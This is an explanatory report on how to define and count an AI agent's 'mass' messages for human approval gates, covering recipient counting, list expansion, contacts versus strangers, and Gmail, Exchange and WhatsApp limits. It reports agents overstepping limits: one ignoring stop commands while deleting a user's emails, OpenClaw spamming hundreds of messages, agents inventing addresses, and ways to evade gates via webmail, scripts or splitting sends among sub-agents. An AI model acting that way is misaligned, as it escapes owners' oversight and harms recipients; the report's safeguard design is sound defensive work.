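# Deciding when an AI agent's messages count as mass communication

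## Why a restriction on mass messages needs a definition

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending an email, rather than only answering in text. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which works out the steps of a task and calls a tool when a step requires one. There is no agreed stricter definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but agents usually plan and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for.

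AI agents now send emails and chat messages and publish posts on their own, and many people want a human to approve an agent's mass messages before they go out. This rule is easy to agree with while "mass" is vague, but software can't apply it until someone decides how many recipients make a message "mass", whether it matters that they know the sender, how to treat a post that isn't addressed to anyone, and whose messages to include in the total.

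### How an agent sends, and where a human can stop it

The simplest way for an AI agent to send messages is through a mail or posting tool, a command that a developer has connected to the model. Anthropic's *Gmail* page for its assistant Claude lists commands named send_message, reply and forward. When Claude calls one of them, it sends an email from the owner's account.

An agent can also send mail without a mail tool by using a website that sends mail, clicking and typing in a browser as a person would. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, pointed out that this is hard to prevent, because an agent with unrestricted use of a computer can register for a free webmail account elsewhere. An agent can also write a script, a short program that sends messages to a mailing list of any length without the model reading any of the finished messages. And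 it can delegate the work to sub-agents, which are other agents it starts to do part of its task.

An approval gate is a point at which the software holds an action until a human allows it. The agent drafts the email, the owner looks at the address and the text, and the send command runs only after a click. By default, Claude asks before every send, reply and forward, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In its Auto mode, these actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. Anthropic also offers a mode for Claude's browser extension in which nothing checks the actions. Sending without approval is a recent option, and nobody had reported harm from it as of August 2026, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026),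 an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The French developer Mistral has an approval gate that covers any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, according to its *Safety and approvals*.

Telling an agent to ask for approval does not guarantee that it will. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to seek approval before acting on her inbox. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, tried to delete her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Training a model to ask works better, though not perfectly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an early browser agent, asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, over 607 test tasks. IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible,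 because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

So why not put a gate in front of every message and leave "mass" undefined? That is roughly where the existing advice ends up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an explicit rule for when an agent should turn to a human:

escalate if p(success) < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here τ is the minimum level of confidence and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The guide counts sending emails among the irreversible actions, so the middle condition holds for every email and the owner has to confirm each one, even a thank-you note. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the resulting problem "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. It adds that too few prompts allow irreversible damage.

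A restriction on mass messages is meant to avoid the dilemma by replacing the middle condition, for messages only, with a numerical one, audience ≥ T. The gate (or an outright ban) applies when the audience reaches the threshold T. Ordinary mail goes through, and the human can focus on the few sends that could do wide damage. But "audience" can mean several things, and the reasons for worrying about it don't all support the same meaning.

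### Harms that grow with the audience

Wasted time is the most familiar of these harms. An unwanted email costs almost nothing to send, but takes each recipient a few seconds to deal with. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Hern's (2012) summary of the paper, *The economics of spam*, noted that the estimated cost includes wanted messages lost in junk folders and servers with more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need. Senders can also waste people's time without selling anything. For example, the agents of AI Village, a public experiment, emailed unrequested thank-you notes to well-known programmers.

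Making writing easier may also harm honest strangers. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of scientific papers, examines what happens when writing takes less effort but readers' attention does not grow. Readers check an ever narrower band of authors, ignoring unknown ones and trusting the best known without checking. The effect reverses if AI cuts the effort of checking twice as fast as the effort of writing, and eventually readers check everything. Email differs from peer review, so the model should not be applied directly to inboxes, but a stranger with a genuine reason to write is in much the same position as an unknown author.

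A single mistake can also do more harm when a message goes to many people. When OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, the agent made five errors that were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. That is a small embarrassment when the email has one addressee. In April 2026, an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI tool to write a program for a marketing email and did not tell it to hide the recipients' addresses from one another. The program sent the email in batches of about 1,000 customers, who could see the addresses of everyone else in their batch. According to AsiaOne's *Nearly 100,000 affected as Bee Cheng Hiang suffers Singapore's first AI-related data breach* (2026), the employee had tested the program but had checked only the activity logs, never an actual test email. The company now has at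 least two employees check every bulk email. A person ran this program, but an agent that writes and runs its own scripts could make the same mistake. Mistakes with bulk email also happen without AI. In 2021, an employee of another Singapore company sent one marketing email to 456,868 people who had withdrawn their consent to receive it, according to PDPC's *Undertaking by Jade E-Services Singapore Pte Ltd*, a record from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission.

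Damage to a person's reputation is different because a message can harm someone who never receives it. The harm depends on how many other people read the accusation and who they are. OpenAI barred users from using Operator to create or distribute content that defames, bullies or harasses others. An AI agent has since published an attack on a programmer.

Messages can also sway public opinion, or appear to show what it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of coordinated agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus, though they separate documented trends from projections. The nearest thing to a real case is the more than 20,000 messages sent to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, an air regulator in Southern California, opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. They came through CiviClick,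 an advocacy platform whose chief executive attributed the number to outreach to over half a million people. Government Technology reports that the agency's security staff grew suspicious and asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the messages. Planning Magazine writes that AI "may have helped" generate the emails, and credits them with swaying the board's 7–5 decision against the rule. One changed vote would have produced a tie. It remains uncertain how much of the text AI wrote and whether it changed anyone's mind.

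All of this matters more because senders cannot take messages back. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* records that a Singapore property manager emailed residents' payment details to the wrong person, then tried to recall the email and failed. A sender can phone one wrong recipient and ask for a deletion, but this is impractical with a hundred thousand. Dealing with the mistake then requires another mass communication, as when Bee Cheng Hiang had to inform the customers whose addresses it had exposed.

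### Four measures and one charity

Rule-makers could measure an audience in four ways. They could count all recipients, the people an agent addresses a message to, or only the strangers among them, leaving out existing contacts, who have a prior relationship with the owner. For a public post, they could estimate its reach, the number of people who see it, including through reposts and forwards. They could also add up totals across agents and over time, so that many small sends count as one large one.

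An invented charity shows how far these come apart. Its agent announces an event in four ways:

- 40 emails to regular volunteers
- 300 emails to strangers
- one post from an account with 80,000 followers
- 100 emails to strangers, split evenly among four sub-agents

Each email goes to a different person, everything happens on one day, and the follower count serves for now as a rough measure of reach. The rank under each measure is in brackets.

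| Announcement | Recipients, per agent | Strangers, per agent | Reach of a public post | Recipients, all agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 emails to volunteers | 40 (2nd) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 40 (3rd) |
| 300 emails to strangers | 300 (1st) | 300 (1st) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 300 (1st) |
| One post, 80,000 followers | 0 (4th) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 80,000 (1st) | 0 (4th) |
| 100 emails through four sub-agents | 25 each (3rd) | 25 each (2nd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 100 (2nd) |

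The order is different in every column. The 300 emails come first in three of them, so most definitions will catch those and differ mainly on the rest. Suppose the charity sets a threshold of 30. If it counts recipients agent by agent, the gate holds the volunteer emails and the 300 but lets the split batch through, because no sub-agent writes to more than 25 people. If it counts only strangers agent by agent, the gate holds only the 300. A threshold on reach holds only the post. If the charity adds up recipients across agents, the gate holds all three batches of email but still lets through the post, which may well have the largest audience of the four.

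Spreading messages over several days can hide a mass mailing, just as splitting them among sub-agents can. One agent writing to 25 strangers a day would reach the same 100 people in four days, but a daily count would never go above 25.

### Misses and false alarms

A restriction on mass messages can fail by letting mass communication through (a miss) or by stopping ordinary communication (a false alarm). Nobody can count these errors, or compare definitions by how many they produce, until they have said which harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

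The 40 volunteer emails are a hard case because the answer depends on the restriction's purpose. If the purpose is to protect strangers' time, stopping the emails is a false alarm, because the volunteers signed up and expect to hear from the charity. If it is to catch repeated errors, stopping them looks sensible, because a wrong date would send 40 people to a locked hall. The Singapore cases give some support to the second view. Bee Cheng Hiang was writing to its own customers, so a rule that counted only strangers could have missed the whole mailing. The people who had withdrawn their consent are harder to classify, because they had dealt with the company before but had also told it to stop writing.

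For reputation, the post is the greater concern, but any measure based on addressees counts it as zero. In the air regulator's case, more than 20,000 messages went to a single public body, so a count of recipients gives one, or about a dozen if each board member counts separately. A rule against manufactured opinion would have to add up messages across their apparent senders. For recall, the emails are the greater concern, because the charity can delete its post (though not other people's copies) but can't delete the 300 emails from their recipients' inboxes.

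A rule-maker can combine measures, and probably should, but each addition brings more prompts. False alarms then add to the approval fatigue described above, and reviewers start to approve messages they should have stopped. To detect this, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rate or very quick responses may mean that nobody is really checking. A coordinator who has clicked "approve" on every note to the volunteers may well do the same for the 300 emails.

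## Counting messages and recipients

Software can count an agent's output in several units, and the choice can change the total a thousandfold. An agent issues tool calls, each call can produce many messages, and each message can go to many people. Those people can be added up in two ways. Addressees are the people each message goes to, summed over all the messages. Distinct recipients are the number of different people reached, each counted once however many messages they get. If Rᵢ is the set of people who get message i, and there are n messages, then:

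addressees = |R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₙ|

distinct recipients = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ|

The bars stand for the number of people in a set, and ∪ merges sets without repeating anyone. The two totals are equal only if nobody gets a second message.

Google limits both messages and recipients for Gmail accounts in Workspace, its office suite. In its example, five messages to the same ten addresses count as 50 total recipients but only 10 unique ones. A paying user can send up to 2,000 messages a day, to at most 10,000 total and 3,000 unique recipients. A single message can have up to 2,000 recipients, including up to 500 outside the organisation. Someone who writes five times to the same 2,000 colleagues uses all of the day's total recipients and two thirds of the unique ones, but five of the 2,000 messages.

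### Tool calls and messages

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count, because they pass through software that the developer controls, but they are a poor guide to the size of the audience. Resend, an email service for developers, lets one call send up to 100 emails. According to Resend's *Send Batch Emails*, each email can have up to 50 addresses in its "to" field, so one call can go to 5,000 addresses. Resend's *MCP Server* lists both batch sending and broadcasts among the tools it offers to AI agents. A broadcast sends one email to a whole segment of the owner's contacts, and the call that starts it looks the same whether the segment has ten people or ten thousand.

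PolicyLayer, a company that sells software for controlling agents' tools, recommends limiting the batch command to ten calls a minute. Its *send-batch-emails* warns that an agent could use the command to spam hundreds of people, and presents the limit as a way to stop a runaway agent from calling it dozens of times a minute. But each call can carry 100 emails, so the limit still allows 1,000 emails a minute, with up to 50,000 addressees. The policy does block the server's other commands by default, including broadcasts, and customers can require approval for a call instead of limiting the rate. A limit on calls is even weaker against a script, because an agent needs only one call to start it.

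Counting messages solves the batch problem but makes the total depend on how the agent divides its mail. One email with 300 addresses in the blind-copy field counts as one message, while sending the same text to each person separately counts as 300. Limiting only the number of addresses per message can stop one email to 300 people but allows 300 emails to one person each. Google explains how an administrator, at a school for example, can set such a limit by counting the "@" signs in an email's recipient field and rejecting any email with too many.

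### The OpenClaw incident

Sometimes an agent sends many messages to few people. At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed "random contacts", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Bloomberg didn't say how many other contacts received messages. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the tool was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understand its risks, as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reported.

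If wasted time is the only harm, it is hard to deny that this was mass communication. At five seconds a message, 500 messages take about 42 minutes in total to deal with, whether they go to two people or 500. The other harms are much smaller with two recipients. A false statement sent 500 times to one couple still reaches only two people, and one conversation is enough to correct it. The owner also finds out at once because he is one of the recipients, whereas the owner of an agent that writes to 500 strangers may find out only when they complain.

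The messages to the couple are therefore better treated as a different fault, runaway repetition, which could be remedied by limiting how many messages one person gets in an hour. Above the limit, the agent should stop rather than ask the owner to approve each further message, since that would flood the owner with requests. A threshold on distinct recipients should catch the messages to random contacts, but the number of those contacts, which determines whether the threshold is met, is missing.

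Microsoft separates the two faults in a similar way. Its *Exchange Online limits* describes a limit on "single-sender mail storms" in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. A mailbox can receive 3,600 messages an hour, of which no more than 33%, or about 1,190, can come from one sender. This limit protects the mail system more than the person reading the mail, and it would have let 500 messages through. An owner who wants to protect people from an agent's repeated messages needs a far lower limit.

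### Microsoft's limit for whole organisations

Microsoft's main limit on outgoing mail counts each message's external recipients, meaning people whose addresses are outside the organisation's own domains. The limit applies to a tenant, which is an organisation's account with all its mailboxes. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) explains that 1,000 messages to one external person count as 1,000, as does one message to a list with 1,000 external members. Microsoft counts recipients after replacing the list, and any lists nested inside it, with the individual members. If the total for the last 24 hours exceeds the limit, Microsoft blocks further external mail until the total drops.

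The allowance depends on L, the number of email licences the organisation has:

limit = 500 × L^0.7 + 9,500

For an organisation with 100 licences, the formula 500 × 100^0.7 + 9,500 gives a limit of 22,059 external recipients a day, which matches the sample figure Microsoft publishes. Because the exponent is below 1, an organisation with ten times as many licences has a limit of 72,446, only about 3.3 times as high. Microsoft designed the limit to prevent misuse of its service, not to decide when a human should look at a message. A business with a single licence gets 10,000 recipients a day, which is generous for one person and far too high to serve as an approval threshold for that person's agent.

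Microsoft changed the allowances of some customers in autumn 2026 but kept the standard formula. According to Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new tenant gets 10% of the standard allowance for its first 30 days and 25% until day 60. The organisation with 100 licences would start with about 2,206 external recipients a day and move to about 5,515 before getting the full 22,059. The allowance for trial tenants fell from 5,000 to 500. Schools and universities with free education licences have a new formula, in which P is the number of purchased licences and F the number of free ones:

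limit = 500 × (P^0.7 + F^0.3) + 9,500

A school with 100 purchased and 1,000 free licences gets a limit of 26,031, so the free licences add only about 4,000. Microsoft planned to finish these changes by the end of November. *Exchange Online tenant outbound email limits (TERRL)*, a help page from the email-signature company Opensense, confirms that the lower allowances have applied since September and that the tenant limit is in force for worldwide customers. Microsoft has postponed the tenant limit for the separate versions of the service for US government bodies and China.

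This limit has two gaps that would matter if an owner relied on it to control an agent. Mail to colleagues doesn't count, so an agent could write to every employee of a large company without using any of the allowance. Mail sent through Azure Communication Services, Microsoft's separate bulk service, doesn't count either, so an agent with access to that service could avoid the limit. Microsoft also at first counted messages more than once if an organisation routed them through another company's system, for example to add a signature, and then back through Exchange Online. A counter for an agent avoids this error if it counts messages only at the last point before they leave.

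### When one address is a list

An email address can belong to a mailing list, and then the number of addresses on a message is almost no guide to how many people will get it. In Exchange Online a list can have 100,000 members. Microsoft's older limit, which allows each mailbox 10,000 recipients a day, counts a list in the organisation's shared address book as one recipient, and older Microsoft guidance recommended lists as the best way to stay under that limit. The organisation's allowance counts each outside member of a list, so a message to a list of 1,000 outside customers uses 1,000 of that allowance but only one of the mailbox's. Microsoft (2026) has since dropped a plan for a further mailbox limit on external recipients.

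Someone who emails a distribution list may not know how many people will receive the message. In November 2016, an IT consultant in Croydon emailed a dynamic distribution list at England's National Health Service (NHS), expecting to reach fewer than 20 people. The mail system selects the members of such a list by a rule, such as everyone in one department. According to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017), a configuration error sent the email to about 840,000 accounts, every one the NHS had in England. People then replied to all, and the system carried 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day. Each reply to all produced another 840,000 emails, so about 600 replies would have been enough to reach that total.

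NHS Digital investigated and did not blame the sender or the people who replied, because none of them could see how large the list was. An approval step that showed only the address would probably have failed too, because the approver would have had no more reason to worry than the consultant did. The contract for the mail system required a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, but the supplier, Accenture, had not put one in place.

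An agent that uses "reply all" sends to everyone on the original message without supplying any addresses itself, so the counter has to take the recipients from the finished message and not from the agent's instructions.

The table compares the cases so far. It assumes that the Resend batch goes to 5,000 different people and contains no lists.

| Messages sent | Number of messages | Addresses entered | Addressees, lists expanded | Distinct recipients |
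|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full batch call through Resend | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Five Gmail messages to the same 2,000 colleagues | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| OpenClaw's messages to Boyd and his wife | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 | 2 |
| The first NHS email | 1 | 1 | about 840,000 | about 840,000 |

A threshold of 1,000 messages would miss all four. A threshold of 1,000 distinct recipients would catch all but the OpenClaw messages, which a limit per person can handle. Distinct recipients, counted after the software expands the lists, are therefore the best main unit for a rule about audience size.

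### Messages attempted and messages delivered

Some of the emails that AI Village's agents tried to send bounced because the agents had made up the addresses. Mail services track which emails arrive. According to its documentation, *Resend Email*, Resend's tool for agents, lists a broadcast's recipients separately by outcomes such as sent, delivered, opened or bounced.

An approval gate has to count attempts, because nobody knows which messages will arrive until they have been sent. Singapore's *Spam Control Act 2007* likewise covers a message whether or not the address exists and whether or not the message reaches it. Counting attempts produces some false alarms, since an email to an address that doesn't exist wastes nobody's time, but an owner would want to know if their agent had invented 200 addresses. Deliveries are the better measure afterwards, for working out how much harm a mailing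 did and whom to contact about it.

Retries can inflate a count of attempts. If a connection fails halfway through a batch, the software may send the whole batch again, which doubles the count of addressees but not the count of distinct recipients. People may still get the email twice. The email service Resend lets developers prevent this by attaching a unique label to a request, so that repeating it within 24 hours doesn't send duplicates.

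### Messages that say the same thing

Counting recipients ignores what the messages say, which causes false alarms. A customer-service agent may answer 150 people in a day about 150 different problems, which is ordinary correspondence in large volume. Singapore's Spam Control Act tests content as well as number. Messages are sent in bulk if they have "the same or similar subject matter" and a person sends more than 100 of them in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days or more than 10,000 in a year. The agent's 150 answers would not meet this test because they concern unrelated problems. The Act treats causing or authorising messages to be sent in the same way as sending them.

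"Subject matter" is broader than wording, and the Act's definitions do not explain how similar two messages must be. A judge can read them and decide. Software that has to decide thousands of times a day needs a score, and a simple one compares the words:

similarity = number of different words found in both messages ÷ number of different words found in either

Suppose the charity's agent sends Ana the invitation "Dear Ana, join us on Saturday for a free repair café at the town hall", and changes only the name for Ben. The two messages share 14 of the 16 different words they contain between them, a similarity of 0.88, and any sensible cut-off would group them together. Suppose instead that the agent reads Ben's website and writes to him, "Since you teach woodwork, would you help neighbours mend broken chairs this weekend?" This message shares no words with Ana's, so their similarity is zero,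 although both recruit for the same event.

Identical text used to be a fairly good sign of a mass mailing because varying it took work. Spammers swapped words to get past filters, but writing 300 substantially different invitations would have taken a person days. A language model can write them in minutes, and Resend's *Batch Sending* lets each email in a batch have its own subject and content. A rule based on similar text would therefore miss the agents that put the most effort into persuading each recipient, and catch the ones that send everyone the same plain notice.

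A second language model could help by comparing the meanings of both invitations and matching them to the same event. But it would also group messages that don't belong together. If a flood closes a parcel depot, 150 customers may each ask where their parcel is, and a customer-service agent may send them all nearly the same answer. These messages are similar in wording and meaning, but each one answers a question from its recipient.

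It seems better to group messages by what prompted them. The invitations all come from one instruction by the owner ("get people to come on Saturday"), while each answer about a parcel comes from a different customer's question. The software gives every instruction an identifier and attaches it to each resulting message, including those from sub-agents and scripts. It can then count the distinct recipients for each identifier without comparing any text. This is easier to automate than judging whether messages are similar, and an agent can't get round it by rewording them.

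If messages are counted by instruction, an owner can avoid the mass communication label by dividing one campaign into ten instructions for 30 people each. Conversely, if an owner tells an agent to "find us new supporters" and leaves it running for a year, all the messages it starts count together, however different they are. A test of common purpose handles both cases better because it groups messages that are meant to bring about the same result. It treats the ten instructions as one campaign, and it may divide the year of looking for supporters into several separate appeals. But someone has to judge the purpose, and an agent's own description of it may be wrong.

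A workable compromise is to group messages automatically by instruction and have a person check for a common purpose when several instructions from one owner look related. Singapore's wording remains useful for that check, since a person can recognise the same subject matter in two texts that share no words. A higher limit on all messages an agent starts, regardless of content, would catch some of what both tests miss.

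### How to count before sending

An owner can turn these choices into a short procedure that runs before any message leaves:

1. Hold all the messages that come from one instruction until the agent has finished preparing them.
2. Replace every list, contact segment and "reply all" with its individual members, including the members of lists inside lists.
3. Merge addresses that belong to the same person.
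4. Count the distinct recipients, add anyone the agent has already written to under the same instruction, and compare the total with the threshold.
5. If the size of any list is unknown, treat the total as over the threshold.

Holding the messages matters because a counter that checks them one at a time reacts too late. If the threshold were 30 and an agent sent 300 separate emails, 29 would go out before the owner could decide whether to allow the mailing. A script should likewise provide its full recipient list before it sends anything.

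Expanding lists is often practical. In Exchange Online, a program can use the request described in Microsoft's *getMailTips* to get a list's total and external member counts before sending. Outlook, Microsoft's email program, already uses such counts to warn people, by default when a list has more than 25 members, according to Microsoft's *MailTips in Exchange Online*. Outlook reads the count from stored data, so the number can be out of date. Microsoft refreshes the membership of dynamic lists every 24 hours. The totals also don't show who is on more than one list, so adding them gives an upper limit on the number of distinct recipients. If the sum is below the threshold, no further check is needed, but if it is above, the software needs the actual membership to find the overlap.

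Merging addresses that seem to belong to one person is less certain. Singapore's Act treats a person with three addresses as three recipients, and Google also counts each address as a unique recipient. For an approval gate, counting addresses separately sometimes causes a false alarm, while merging two different people can cause the gate to miss a mass mailing. The software should therefore merge addresses only when the owner's contact records link them, never because the names look alike. If an agent tries six guesses at one person's address, all six should count, since some may belong to other people.

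The last step is the strictest, and it will sometimes stop an email to a club with five members. The owner can avoid repeated prompts by recording the size of a small list once and checking it from time to time. An estimate should not replace the count, because the NHS consultant's estimate was wrong. Microsoft is similarly cautious, requiring lists of 5,000 or more members either to accept mail only from named senders or to have a moderator approve each message. A message that nobody approves expires without being sent.

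The charity's threshold is now 50 distinct recipients, and its agent has prepared three emails about the event in a single batch call. The first goes to the volunteers' list, which has 40 members. The second goes to 12 named people, seven of whom are also on the volunteers' list, two under a different address. The third goes to a neighbourhood list that another charity runs. The agent has entered only 14 addresses, but expanding the volunteers' list gives 52 addressees, not counting the neighbourhood list. Removing the five repeated addresses leaves 47, and merging the two people who have a second address leaves 45. Five new people on the neighbourhood list would be enough to reach the threshold, and the agent can't tell how many there are, so the gate holds the batch. The coordinator can approve all three emails, or drop the one to the neighbourhood list and let the other two go to 45 people.

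## Telling strangers from existing contacts

Of the 45 recipients of the charity's last batch of emails, 40 are volunteers who gave it their addresses so it could write to them. Suppose the other five have never dealt with the charity. Counting distinct recipients doesn't distinguish these five from the volunteers, although only the five would be surprised to hear from the charity.

There are two good reasons to count strangers more heavily than existing contacts, or to count only strangers. First, strangers did not ask for the message, and they have to work out who sent it and whether the sender is genuine before they can decide to ignore it, as did the well-known programmers whom AI Village's agents thanked. Second, an owner's routine mail goes mostly to people the owner already knows, so a rule that ignores those people causes far fewer false alarms. Nylas, which sells developers a way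 to connect their software to email, advises that most agents in regular use need to reach only one or two domains, the owner's and the customer's. This is a vendor's impression rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible for agents that answer customers or arrange meetings.

Nylas recommends rejecting mail to all other domains. It acknowledges that this would severely limit a sales agent, which has to write to new people, and suggests a volume limit and human approval for such agents. Counting strangers similarly lets any agent write to a limited number of unfamiliar people before a human review.

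### Four tests for an existing contact

Software can't observe a relationship, so a rule has to rely on some record of one. The obvious tests make different mistakes:

| Test | Someone it wrongly accepts as a contact | Someone it wrongly treats as a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the address book | A plumber who came once in 2019 | A volunteer who signed up on paper |
| Wrote first | A spammer | A supplier who has only ever answered the owner's emails |
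| Replied in the last year | Someone who replied "please stop" | A volunteer who reads every email and never answers |
| Gave consent | Someone who agreed to event reminders and gets a fundraising appeal | The owner's sister |

An address book is the easiest record to check and probably the least reliable. People save an address after one meeting and rarely delete it. An agent that can edit the address book may also turn strangers into contacts by accident, for example by saving 300 addresses from a website before it writes to them. The software should therefore check recipients against a copy of the address book made before the owner gave the instruction.

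A list of approved domains is even cruder. Nylas warns that it allows an email to the wrong person at an approved company. If one customer uses Gmail, approving that customer's domain approves everyone with a Gmail address. Colleagues don't necessarily know each other either, especially in an organisation as large as the NHS.

The "wrote first" test works best for replies. Nylas recommends taking a reply's recipients from the original message's sender and reply-to fields and ignoring any that the model proposes. That way, an instruction hidden in an incoming email can't make the agent add a new address. The test is weaker for a new mailing, because someone who once asked about hiring the hall has not asked to hear about every repair café.

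A recent reply is better evidence that someone is an existing contact, because the person chose to answer. The software still has to recognise refusals and ignore automatic out-of-office messages. It also has to use replies to earlier messages, because an approval gate acts before anyone can respond to the new one.

A consent test comes closest to the reason for treating strangers differently, but it needs records of what each person agreed to and whether they have changed their mind. In Singapore, 456,868 people got a marketing email after withdrawing their consent, and an address-book test would probably have accepted many of them as existing contacts.

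WhatsApp may make it easier to check whether someone has agreed to receive messages from a stranger. Qureshi (2026) reports in *WhatsApp is Making it Harder for Strangers to Message You on iPhone* that the service has started testing six-character keys for usernames, meant to reduce spam and keep phone numbers private. If a stranger needs the key to write first, giving them the key amounts to permission to write.

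A usable rule combines two of the tests. A person is an existing contact if they have agreed to this kind of message, or if they and the owner have each written to the other in the last year. Requiring messages in both directions excludes the spammer, whom the owner never answered, and the prospect, who never answered the owner. The one-year limit excludes the plumber. Someone who has asked for no more messages shouldn't get any, so their address belongs on a block list that applies regardless of any threshold. If the records are unclear, the software should treat the person as a stranger, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt.

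### WhatsApp's limits for businesses

WhatsApp applies a strict version of the "wrote first" test to businesses. When a user writes to a business, a 24-hour customer service window opens, and the business's replies during that window don't count toward its messaging limit. Outside such windows, Meta limits how many different phone numbers the business can deliver messages to in a moving 24-hour period, as Meta's *Messaging Limits* explains. The limit applies to people, not messages, as the marketing-software company Insider One notes in *Messaging Limits for WhatsApp*, so ten messages to one customer count only once.

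The limit rises in steps:

| People per 24 hours | How a business gets this limit |
|---|---|
| 250 | It applies to every new business portfolio, the account that groups a company's phone numbers |
| 2,000 | The business verifies its identity, has a partner do so, or delivers 2,000 messages to different people in 30 days using highly rated message templates; Meta then checks the quality of its messages |
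| 10,000, then 100,000, then unlimited | The limit rises automatically, one step at a time, if message quality is high and the business has used at least half its current limit in the last seven days |

A business that earns the second step by sending messages needs at least eight days, because it can reach only 250 new people a day. After that, each automatic increase takes effect within six hours of the business meeting the conditions. Requiring a business to use half its limit makes sense for a company that sells a messaging service and wants to give capacity to customers who need it. It would be a poor model for an owner's approval threshold, because an agent would earn more freedom by sending more messages.

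Until October 2025, Meta set a separate messaging limit for each phone number. A newly registered number could message 250 people a day, so a business with ten new numbers could reach 2,500. All the numbers in a portfolio now share one limit, and a single number can use it up. According to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, existing portfolios received the highest limit that any of their numbers had. Meta also stopped lowering limits when a quality rating falls. Previously, a number flagged for poor quality for seven days dropped to the next lower limit.

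If the charity opened a new business account and sent its announcement to the 40 volunteers and the 300 strangers, it would reach WhatsApp's limit after 250 people. A volunteer of ten years would count toward that limit just as a stranger would, unless they had written to the charity within the last day. WhatsApp therefore separates people in a current conversation from everyone else, which is a narrower distinction than the one between contacts and strangers. An owner has better records of who knows whom and can use a different distinction.

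Meta also limits how many marketing messages each user receives, like the per-person limit that would have stopped OpenClaw's repeated iMessages. If the user responds to one, marketing messages in the next 24 hours don't count towards Meta's limit.

### Messages that get no reply

In October 2025 WhatsApp announced a test of a different limit, on messages to people who don't answer. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) describes a monthly cap for individuals and businesses. WhatsApp was trying different numbers in several countries and would warn senders who came close. Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients* explains that repeated messages to the same person all count, and that a reply removes them from the tally. The Apple news site 9to5Mac quotes the example of someone who meets a person at a conference and sends three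 messages, all of which count until the person responds.

Suppose the charity's agent writes once to each of the 300 strangers and 60 reply. The tally of unanswered messages falls from 300 to 240. If the agent then sends a reminder to everyone who hasn't answered, the tally rises to 480, while the number of distinct recipients is still 300. The cap therefore discourages pestering, which wouldn't show up in a count of people. But it doesn't help before the first mailing, when nobody has had a chance to reply. It could also favour messages that provoke any reply, including an angry one.

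WhatsApp later applied a simpler limit to some users. El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*, an October 2026 article in a Colombian newspaper, reports that since September WhatsApp has allowed some users to start only 150 new chats a month. Existing chats don't count. Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026) gives the same number for personal accounts but says the limit began in 2024. September 2026 is more likely, since WhatsApp was still testing different numbers in late 2025.

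Under this limit, a coordinator with a personal account could write to half of the 300 strangers in a month, and to any volunteer with an existing chat as often as needed. A single message from years ago is enough to make someone a contact, so this test has the same weakness as an address book.

WhatsApp has a separate limit on broadcasts, in which a user sends one message to a list of people. When WhatsApp announced the limit in March 2025, it planned to allow individuals at least 30 broadcasts a month, according to Dataconomy's *whatsapp business gets hit with new messaging limits* (2025). Each broadcast counts as one message toward the limit, regardless of how many people are on the list.

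### A false alarm to every contact

Some messages do more harm when they go to existing contacts than when they go to strangers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with an email account, memory that lasted between sessions, access to a shared chat server and unrestricted use of tools. At the start, the researchers told the agents to send greeting emails to members of the lab and gave them only the names.

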